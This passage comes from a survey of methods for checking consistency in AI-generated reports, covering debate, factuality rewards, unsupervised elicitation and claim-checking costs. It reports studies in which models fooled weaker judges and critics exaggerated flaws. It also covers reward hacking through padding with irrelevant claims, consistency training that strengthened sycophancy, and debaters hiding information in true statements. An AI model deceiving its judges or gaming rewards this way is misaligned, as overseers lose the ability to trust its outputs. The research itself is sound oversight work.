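Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models in this kind of debate, using questions about passages of several thousand words, but the prover hardly changed during training and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample debate, the sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, which is an error of combination, although the researchers didn't measure how often this happened. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. But the models had only 1–8 billion parameters and the debates were short, so weak models may be enough to explain the failure. The study also didn't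 test obfuscated arguments.

### Experiments with recent models

Nobody seems to have tested cross-examination of saved copies with recent models, or measured how often debate catches errors that appear only when correct claims are combined. The 2025 and 2026 experiments mostly test whether debate helps a judge decide if an answer is right.

Debate does seem to help human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate between two models, but fell by 1.3% after consultancy, in which one model argues without an opponent. The judges could question only the current debaters, who knew how the debate had gone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models as judges. Debate improved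 people's accuracy, but its effect on weaker models ranged from significant gains to losses.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, help to explain the mixed results with models. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and the table shows the change compared with consultancy:

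| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. With only five pairings, this is more of a hypothesis than a rule. After adding a test on mathematics, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave a simpler condition in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which is that the judge must be capable enough. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. In a preliminary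 test, letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect either.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family. One copy of the model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged whether the final answers were right. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

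The critic also learned to fool the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same work, describes critiques full of bold type and capital letters that insisted solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The researchers accept that the critic may lie, since they plan to keep only the solver's first answer after training. Accuracy collapsed unless they limited the length of the critiques, but a limit of 150 words might leave too little room to explain how several correct-looking steps conflict.

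In both of these studies, the judge saw the whole solution and never had to narrow the dispute to one sub-claim. They therefore show that criticism can help, but they don't test that narrowing, which is the part of debate prone to errors of combination. Kenton and colleagues also scored only the final answer, so a solution could count as correct even if its steps didn't fit together.

Even a correct verdict may leave the judge with a false impression of something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true claims, and can choose the set, wording and order to suit another purpose. They analyse a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination, in which a debater reports a series of probabilities and the judge accepts small errors. The debater can shift each report slightly to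 pass on information about a question the judge is not assessing. Each report passes its check, but the total information passed on can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Holland and colleagues' partial remedy is to compare the reports over several rounds and look for a persistent shift, which makes more work for the judge. They measure how much information gets through, but not whether it would mislead anyone. An experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that it could, because most of the models they tested came to believe rumours from posts that were all true.

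## Training models to be consistent

Developers can also use the scores from claim-by-claim checking as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This training does nothing to remove errors that don't affect the score.

### Claim scores as rewards

Suppose a model writes two versions of the trial report. The published article gives 35 dropouts, while an outdated registry entry gives 30:

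| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 120 | 120 |
| Completed | 85 | 85 |
| Dropped out | 35 | 30 |
| Everyone did one or the other | Yes | Yes |
| Claims with a source | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) uses a reward based on the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. (The extra one avoids dividing by zero if an answer has no claims.) Both versions get 4/5, or 0.8, so this reward does not favor the consistent one. A more honest report could score lower. If version 2 warned readers that five people were missing, and the checker found no source for the warning, its reward would fall to 4/6, or about 0.67.

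Chen and colleagues, who work at Meta, were concerned about other shortcuts. A model can get a high share of supported claims by writing one safe fact instead of fifty. If the reward also counts supported claims, the model can add facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The full reward is therefore

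*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*R*,

where *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims. *R* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of this reward. These are averages over six benchmarks, with GPT-4o judging which answers were better:

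| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share of supported claims only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| With detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| With relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| With both | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The model with the highest share of supported claims wrote the least useful answers. Adding the relevance term fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy. Answers became more detailed even without the detail term, and the main model was trained without it.

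*R* is the only part of the reward that involves reading the whole answer, so only *R* could reflect the missing five people. But the judge's task is to compare general quality, and an answer can lose at most 0.1. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims to the trial report would raise the first term from 4/5 to 14/15, a gain of 0.13. Chen and colleagues measured support and preference, with no human checks. They did not measure whether the claims in an answer contradicted each other.

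Other researchers could not fully reproduce the gains. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained one base model with each of five methods, including Chen and colleagues'. None was substantially better than the base model. One method had the highest share of supported claims because its biographies shrank to a single sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. The reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method used only a tenth of the original training steps, so it doesn't show that the full method fails.

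Amatya and colleagues also found that Chen and colleagues' reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, which appeared in 36% of the biographies written by the model trained on it. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model learned to raise its score without doing the task better. But the share ranged from about 36% to 46% among the methods that wrote long answers, so although the reward favours padding, these figures don't show that training on it produced more.

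Some rewards penalize omissions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward based on both whether an answer's claims are true and how much of a checklist of facts it covers. If the checklist included the side effects that made people leave the trial, a report that omitted those side effects would lose points. The "consistency" in the title is between the answer and the base model's existing knowledge, so the reward would not penalize a report for the missing five people.

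Rewarding a judge model for agreement between single checks and an overall verdict could make it worse at catching these errors. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes training a judge so that its verdict on a set of rules fits the base model's verdicts on each rule alone. This is reasonable when complying with the set means complying with each rule. But for the trial report, a similar reward would train the judge to approve the whole because each claim had passed.

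### Contrast-consistent search

Consistency can also serve as a training signal when nobody knows the right answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) uses it to look for what a model represents as true, which may differ from what the model writes. Its method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It records the model's internal activations for both and, without changing the model, trains a small classifier, called a probe, to convert them into probabilities that each statement is true.

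If *p* is the probability for the "Yes" statement and *q* the probability for the "No" statement, the loss that training minimizes is

(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first part is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. By itself, it would allow the probe to answer 50% to everything, so the second part penalizes uncertainty:

| *p* | *q* | First part | Second part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
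| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

On ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

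The main weakness is that a right answer and a wrong one can have the same loss, as in the first two rows of the table. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could set *p* to 1 and *q* to 0 whenever a question contains the word "banana", and do the reverse otherwise. Both parts of the loss would then be zero, whatever the true answers were.

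The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether film reviews were positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted that opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

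A simpler method that ignores consistency made predictions similar to those of contrast-consistent search, which suggests that the consistency condition contributed little. Farquhar and colleagues expect richer consistency conditions to have the same problem, because a capable model can also represent other people's beliefs, which may be consistent too.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second condition, that a model should be able to predict each label from the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a set of statements as true or false without human help, then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It looks for the labels with the highest score

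*U* = α*P* − *I*.

The model estimates the probability of each label given all the other labelled statements, and *P* is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. *I* is the number of conflicts between pairs of labels, and α sets the balance between *P* and *I*.

For example, "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "lying is more harmless than honesty" cannot both be true, so accepting both raises *I*. If the method accepts the first statement, a model that understands harmlessness should find it easier to predict that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. *P* is therefore higher when the labels reflect one concept.

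There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one gradually:

1. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight.
2. It picks a statement and gives it the label that the model finds most likely, given the others.
3. It resolves any conflict this creates by choosing the consistent pair of labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls, it keeps the change with a probability that is lower for larger falls and shrinks as the search continues.

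Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. The method can also revisit a statement and correct its label.

Wen and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on different labels. The table also includes contrast-consistent search, which uses a probe instead:

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
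| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not tested |

The labels in the third row came from crowdworkers, one per example, and ICM outperformed them. In the last task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

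Results on misconceptions were only moderately worse without consistency, so it was not the main reason for this success. But it was essential for choosing between responses, where the method without it nearly always gave every example the same label. The rules cover only two labels at a time, so accepting all four trial claims would not increase *I*. *P* could reflect the conflict, because the model predicts each label from all the others. Wen and colleagues think *P* probably enforces complicated relations of this kind, but they did not test that directly.

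ICM fails when the model has no way to infer the intended concept. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as the better of two. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the task revealed this preference.

A harder problem arises when another concept is more prominent than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested contrast-consistent search and an alternative to ICM that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to label whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched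 the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

The methods' confidence was also about as high on political values, which have no agreed answer, as on mathematics. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

### Rewarding agreement between answers

Later work rewards a model directly for giving compatible answers to related questions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a general form:

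ordinary training objective + λ × consistency of a group of answers.

The group of answers can be any size, so a developer could ask for all the trial figures and reward the model only if they added up. Most of the paper's consistency conditions, however, compare two answers. Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary training objective because a model can avoid contradictions by saying very little, for example by reporting only the enrolment figure.

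Recent methods reward several kinds of agreement:

- *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) gives a judge +1 for making the same choice when two options swap places and −1 for changing it, in addition to a reward for being correct.
- *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) extends rewards for reaching the same final answer to questions in several languages, without using the correct answer.
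- *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards agreement between the rules a model states and its behaviour. If a model states that it refuses certain requests but then complies, training can make it refuse or make it state a looser rule.

Rewarding a model for consistent answers can strengthen a mistake if training doesn't check them against correct ones. Suppose the correct answer to questions about the trial's dropouts is 35, but a model answers "30" 60% of the time and "35" the rest. If training rewards the majority answer, "30" becomes more common and accuracy falls from 40% towards zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives a model towards the answer it was already most likely to give.

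*From the Inside Out* (2026) followed a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on competition mathematics. Rewarding the model for matching its own majority answer made its answers agree much faster than rewarding correct answers did, but accuracy did not rise to match. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that this kind of training can help at first and then collapse. Some methods try to intervene before a wrong majority answer takes over, but they still base the reward on the model's own answers.

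### Consistent falsehoods

Even a reward that covered every claim in a report would not distinguish a true account from a consistent false one. Version 2 of the trial report can be made consistent by changing any one of its three figures, so a model could learn to make whichever change is easiest to defend. In an example from Pres and colleagues' paper, a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, and training is meant to make its other answers agree. But Japan has had four emperors since Meiji, so the training would spread the mistake.

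Some evidence suggests that consistency training can reinforce bad behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes tests on models that researchers had deliberately given various faults. The training reduced some faults, such as reward hacking, but increased others, especially sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The study attributes the difference to how stable each behaviour is. Training tends to remove a fault that appears under only some wordings of a request, but strengthens one that appears under all of them. Models that develop such faults naturally may respond differently.

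Pres and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty, but argue that it makes deception harder to sustain and easier to detect. If a model claims that 90 people completed the trial when only 85 did, it must also add five people to the hospital totals, the age groups and the final test results. Each altered figure is another one that an outside record could contradict. If an auditor checks each figure with a 5% chance, a single false figure will probably escape. If the lie requires 20 false figures, and the auditor chooses each check independently, the chance of checking at least one of them is

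1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Nobody seems to have tested whether consistency training makes lies easier to catch. The closest results concern accuracy. ICM can recover the truth by looking for coherent labels when the model already represents the truth well, and *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for models whose initial expectations are close to reality. But when Paleka and colleagues made a forecaster more consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

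The argument also depends on outside evidence that the model can't control. Twenty false figures are no easier to catch than one if nobody has a record to compare them with. *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* raises a related concern that methods like ICM may fail where people hold consistent, prominent beliefs that are wrong, because the available records may repeat the mistake. Some lies also need very few other false claims to stay consistent. For example, a report that gave the wrong reason for one participant's departure might not have to change anything else.

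## What each kind of check costs and catches

Training doesn't remove the need to check finished reports, and the work grows quickly with the number of claims compared at once. Suppose a report has 100 claims, and a judge wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of the consistent groups it reads:

| Claims per check | Number of checks | False alarms expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 50 |
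| 3 | 161,700 | 1,617 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 39,212 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

If exactly one pair of claims conflicts and the judge finds it, only about one alarm in 51 is real. The judge's false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.02% for a check of all the pairs to produce one false alarm on average. Checking every group of four claims to find the trial report's conflict would produce about 39,000 false alarms. The check in the last row appears to take little work, but a judge is unlikely to be as accurate on 100 claims as on two.

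A search that chooses each group based on earlier answers, as QXR does, avoids most of this work. He and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of answers such a search needs, since each answer of "consistent" or "inconsistent" can at best halve the number of possible conflicts. With 3,921,225 possible groups of four, any method that always finds the right one needs at least 22 answers in the worst case. QuickXplain needs at most about 45, so a better search could save at most about half of its calls. But every answer has to be right. A judge that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets 45 answers in a row right only 64% of the time.

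### Random samples

A checker could instead test random parts of the report. A random half of the 100 claims contains all four trial claims with probability

50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 ≈ 5.9%.

For a 90% chance that at least one sample contains the whole conflict, the checker needs 39 random halves. Other sample sizes compare as follows:

| Claims in each sample | Chance that one sample contains the conflict | Samples needed for 90% | Claims read in total |
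|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | about 43,000 | about 430,000 |
| 50 | 5.9% | 39 | 1,950 |
| 80 | 40% | 5 | 400 |
| 100 | 100% | 1 | 100 |

Sampling this way is worthwhile only if the judge misses conflicts in long lists that it would notice in shorter ones.

Small samples work much better when conflicts are widespread. Property testing is the study of how to tell, from a small part of something, whether the whole has a property or is far from having it. Suppose a collection of claims concerns *n* unknowns, and each claim mentions *k* of them. The collection is ε-far from consistent if at least ε*n*ᵏ claims must be removed for the rest to all be true. Alon and Shapira proved in *Testing Satisfiability* that, for such a collection, most samples of a certain number of unknowns reveal a conflict. That number depends on ε, *k* and how many values each unknown can take, but not on *n*.

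The test picks some unknowns at random, collects every claim that mentions only those unknowns, and checks whether these claims can all be true at once. As *New Graph and Hypergraph Container Lemmas with Applications in Property Testing* (2024) explains, the test never rejects a consistent collection, because any part of a consistent collection is also consistent.

To see why the size of the collection doesn't matter, suppose 100 hospitals each gave a low or a high dose, and a report states for every pair whether the two doses were the same or different. If someone had filled in these 4,950 claims by tossing a coin, a sample of five hospitals would almost always be enough. Five hospitals have ten claims between them, which can read in 1,024 ways, and only 16 of those are consistent. The sample therefore reveals a conflict with probability

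1 − 16/1,024 ≈ 98%,

and it would do so even if there were a million hospitals.

Suppose instead that only one claim is false. A random sample of five hospitals includes both hospitals in that claim only 0.2% of the time (10 in 4,950). Here ε is 1/100², or 0.0001. Any tester needs a number of unknowns at least proportional to 1/ε, which would be about 10,000 hospitals, and the report has only 100.

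The general guarantees are also too weak for most reports. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of unknowns required in *New Graph and Hypergraph Container Lemmas* is

*qk*³/ε,

where *q* is the number of possible values. For two doses and an ε of 0.05, that is 320 hospitals. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *A Subsampling Theorem for Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Large Arity*, proved a bound that grows much more slowly with *q*, which could help with quantities such as dates that have many possible values. But it also contains *k*¹² and 1/ε⁷, so for these hospitals it runs into the trillions. The researchers did not try to make the constants small.

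These guarantees also assume that the number of claims grows as fast as *n*ᵏ. In most reports, each figure appears in only a few claims. Fei (2025), in *Unbounded-width CSPs are Untestable in a Sublinear Number of Queries*, studied this sparser case, where a tester picks an unknown and asks to see the claims about it one at a time. For many kinds of claim, the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of unknowns, even if a fixed share of the claims would have to be removed to make the rest consistent. One such kind is the claim that two hospitals gave different doses when there are three possible doses. Earlier work had shown that with two possible doses, the number of questions grows roughly with the square root of *n*. Fei also points out that if a large collection of unknowns has only a handful of claims, the sampled unknowns will probably appear in none of them. Sampling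 misses an isolated conflict in a long report for much the same reason.

Sampling is more useful for estimating how common conflicts are. Semnani and colleagues used their random sample of 700 facts to estimate that Wikipedia contains between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts that contradict something else in it. But they searched the whole encyclopedia for evidence against each sampled fact. If they had compared the 700 facts only with each other, they would probably have found almost no contradictions.

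### Grouping claims

If a checker sorts 100 claims into ten groups of ten and compares claims only within each group, it has 450 pairs or 2,100 sets of four to check. At a 1% false-alarm rate, checking those pairs produces four or five false alarms, instead of the 50 from checking every pair among the 100 claims. But the checker can only catch a conflict if the claims involved are in the same group. Random grouping would put all four claims of a particular four-claim conflict together only 0.05% of the time.

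Different ways of grouping claims catch different conflicts. Grouping by trial keeps the four trial claims together, but could separate two trials that count the same patients. Grouping by quantity can reveal that one page of a report gives an enrolment of 120 and another gives 115, but it separates enrolments, completions and dropouts, so nobody would add them up. Grouping by date separates the March completions from the June dropouts, which hides the mistake of combining them.

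Putting a claim in several groups avoids some of these gaps. In VeriSpec, the system for finding contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec, 162 of the 405 rules had more than one topic. Checking all the topic groups took 160 calls and revealed more conflicts than grouping the rules by section. However, Xie and colleagues defined a conflict as a clash between two rules, so their search wasn't designed to find conflicts that appear only when three rules are combined.

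He et al. also list a method that compares each claim only with the claims most similar to it. If each claim is compared with ten others, a report with 100 claims needs at most 1,000 comparisons. The method relies on conflicting claims being similar, such as "the trial enrolled 120 people" and "the trial enrolled 115 people", so it would miss a conflict between two claims with little wording in common.

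### Cheap checks first

Some systems use a first stage that needs little compute to choose which comparisons go to a second stage that needs more. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, CoFiTCheck, built for Chinese financial documents, where the same figure may appear in several tables. The auditor's reports in its data contained an average of 8,825 numbers each, which make about 39 million pairs.

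CoFiTCheck works in two stages:

1. A small language model represents each number as a list of values that captures its meaning in the table. Software keeps only the pairs whose representations are similar.
2. A larger model reads both tables for each remaining pair and decides whether the two numbers describe the same fact. The researchers hid the numbers themselves, so the model couldn't simply match equal ones.

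A simple program can then check whether the matched numbers are equal. The first stage made an enormous difference to the time per document. These times are for four consumer graphics cards, and the first two are estimates:

| First stage | Time per document |
|---|---|
| None, so the larger model compares every pair | 12.9 days |
| Hand-written rules that group numbers by attributes such as date | 15.8 hours |
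| Similarity of meaning | 40.8 seconds |

On auditors' reports, the system found 86.9% of the pairs that described the same fact, and 87.0% of the pairs it reported were correct. These figures measure how well it matches numbers, not how many real errors it finds. It can check only facts that appear more than once, and just over 20% of facts did. It would never compare the trial's 120, 85 and 30, because they are different quantities.

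The second stage can't recover conflicts that the first stage discards. If the first stage keeps 95% of the real conflicts and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A second stage can also reduce false alarms. For example, a second judge could recheck the 50 false alarms from the pairwise check. If it made independent errors at the same 1% rate, it would clear nearly all of them with only 50 more calls, but it would clear far fewer if it shared the first judge's mistakes.

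Exact checks make a good first stage where they apply. Once a program has extracted the figures, it can add up participants, recalculate averages and look for loops in a timeline almost instantly, with no false alarms if the rules and the extracted figures are right. If a sum fails, the program can send it to a person, who might discover that five people are still taking the drug. A person still needs to read the reports that pass, because a report can leave out the side effects even when all its figures are correct.

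### Keeping shared facts in one place

People or AI agents can also save work by preventing conflicts as they write. They can keep one table of definitions and figures, with a date, unit and source for each, and copy from it. Checking 100 claims against the table takes 100 comparisons, while checking every pair of claims takes 4,950. The table also fixes the meaning of each term in advance, whereas cross-examination has to establish it during a debate.

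This works only if the table is right and everyone uses it. A wrong figure in the table will appear consistently throughout the report, so comparing sections won't reveal it. The entries can also conflict with each other, so the table needs its own checks.

The table must also record enough detail. Without a date column, 85 completions in March and 90 in June look like a contradiction. *Global Coherence* describes a way to find missing columns. Software looks for two situations that the table records identically but the rules treat differently, then adds a field that distinguishes them. In 200 simulated purchasing projects, this cost 28% as much as sharing every available field. The rules changed during each project. With only the original fields, the software accepted 3,961 invalid purchases when it kept the old rules and blocked 2,618 valid ones when it applied the new rules. The full method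 made no errors, but this was guaranteed because the simulation was small enough for software to check every situation. Real projects may also depend on facts that nobody thought to list as possible fields.

A copied figure can go out of date. In another test from *Global Coherence*, an AI agent handling phone accounts read a fact that changed before the agent acted on it. Checking the action against company policy missed the problem in all ten runs, but checking whether everything the agent had read was still current caught it every time. The researchers introduced these changes deliberately, so the test doesn't show how often they happen.

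Each shared limit also needs an owner, a person or program that enforces it, as in the TeamBench runs. This takes one check per action and assumes that the owner counts the right thing. The owner can also stop work too early. When software stopped a team before it had fewer than five command runs left, the team stayed within the limit but left part of it unused.

A team can also reduce the number of comparisons by sending all shared information through one hub. Ten writers need 45 comparisons if they each check their drafts against all the others, but only ten if they each check against a hub. The overlaps then form a tree, so pairwise agreement is enough for the drafts to be consistent as a whole, provided the hub holds the shared facts themselves. An editor who receives only summaries may lack the detail that reveals a conflict. *Global Coherence* reports experiments on parts of this approach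 but leaves a test of the whole team design to future work.

### Human review

People's time can easily cost more than the model calls. Pang and colleagues report that experts typically take tens of hours to check a financial document by hand. An earlier tool, AutoCheck, reduced auditors' working hours by 52–68%, but Pang and colleagues give no such figure for their own system.

Confirming that a fact is consistent takes more reading than showing that it isn't. One contradictory passage is enough to show a conflict, but the people who labelled Semnani and colleagues' test set reviewed an average of 21 passages for each fact they judged consistent. False alarms add to this work, and they made up nearly half of the flagged facts in the random sample from Wikipedia.

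A stricter standard for reporting conflicts can save much of this time. Two reviewers independently examined every conflict that VeriSpec reported, but Xie and colleagues don't say how long this took. If each reviewer needed 15 minutes per report, VeriSpec's 13 reports would take 6.5 hours. The version without its standard of proof produced 221 reports, which would take about 110 hours and yield fewer confirmed conflicts. Even 6.5 hours of reviewers' time would probably cost more than the $55.62 for model calls.

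### Comparing the designs

The table below compares the main designs on the errors from the opening section. "Some" means a check can catch part of the problem, and "untested" marks combinations that nobody seems to have tested directly. The other entries are based on how the check works or on the evidence in the last column. The table leaves out consistency training because nobody seems to have measured whether it reduces these errors in reports.

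| Error | Each claim alone | Pairs or groups | Whole set or text | Rules or solver | Debate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cost for 100 claims* | 100 calls | 4,950 calls for all pairs, or 450 within ten equal groups | 1 call, or up to about 45 to locate a four-claim conflict | Usually little computing, plus the work of writing rules and extracting claims | At least 3 calls per dispute | Counts from the methods |
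| Figures that don't add up | No | Pairs no, groups untested | Some | Yes, with the right rule | Untested | Song and colleagues: GPT-4o scored 0.710 out of 1 on sets that included larger conflicts |
| A figure from the wrong experiment | Yes, if the check traces its origin | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Alfaqeeh and colleagues: looking up only the value passed 87–95% of such figures |
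| Figures with different dates or units | Untested | Untested | Some | Yes, if the records include them | Untested, though cross-examination targets shifts in meaning | Semnani and colleagues: CLAIRE flagged differences between years, but they did not count how often |
| Facts about different people merged | No | Some | Untested | Untested | Untested | Chiang and Lee: automatic grouping found a 9-point gap where people found 16 |
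| True events in a misleading order | No | Some | Some | Untested | Untested | Zheng and colleagues: about 50% for separate claims, 65% for comparing event order and 64% for whole texts, where 50% is chance |
| A misleading omission | No | No, without outside evidence | Some | Untested | Untested | Yi: models had particular trouble when a message left something out |
| Actions that together exceed a limit | No | Untested | Some | Yes, if software enforces the limit | Untested | *Global Coherence*: 5 of 5 ordinary runs exceeded it, 4 of 5 with a visible count and 0 of 5 with enforcement |
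| Probabilities that don't fit together | No | Some | Some | Yes, with the right rule | Untested | Kotawala: 15% of groups stayed clearly incoherent after a model combined the answers, and none after the exact repair |
| Related evidence treated as independent | No | Some | Untested | Untested | Untested | Kohli: nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, measured using known answers |
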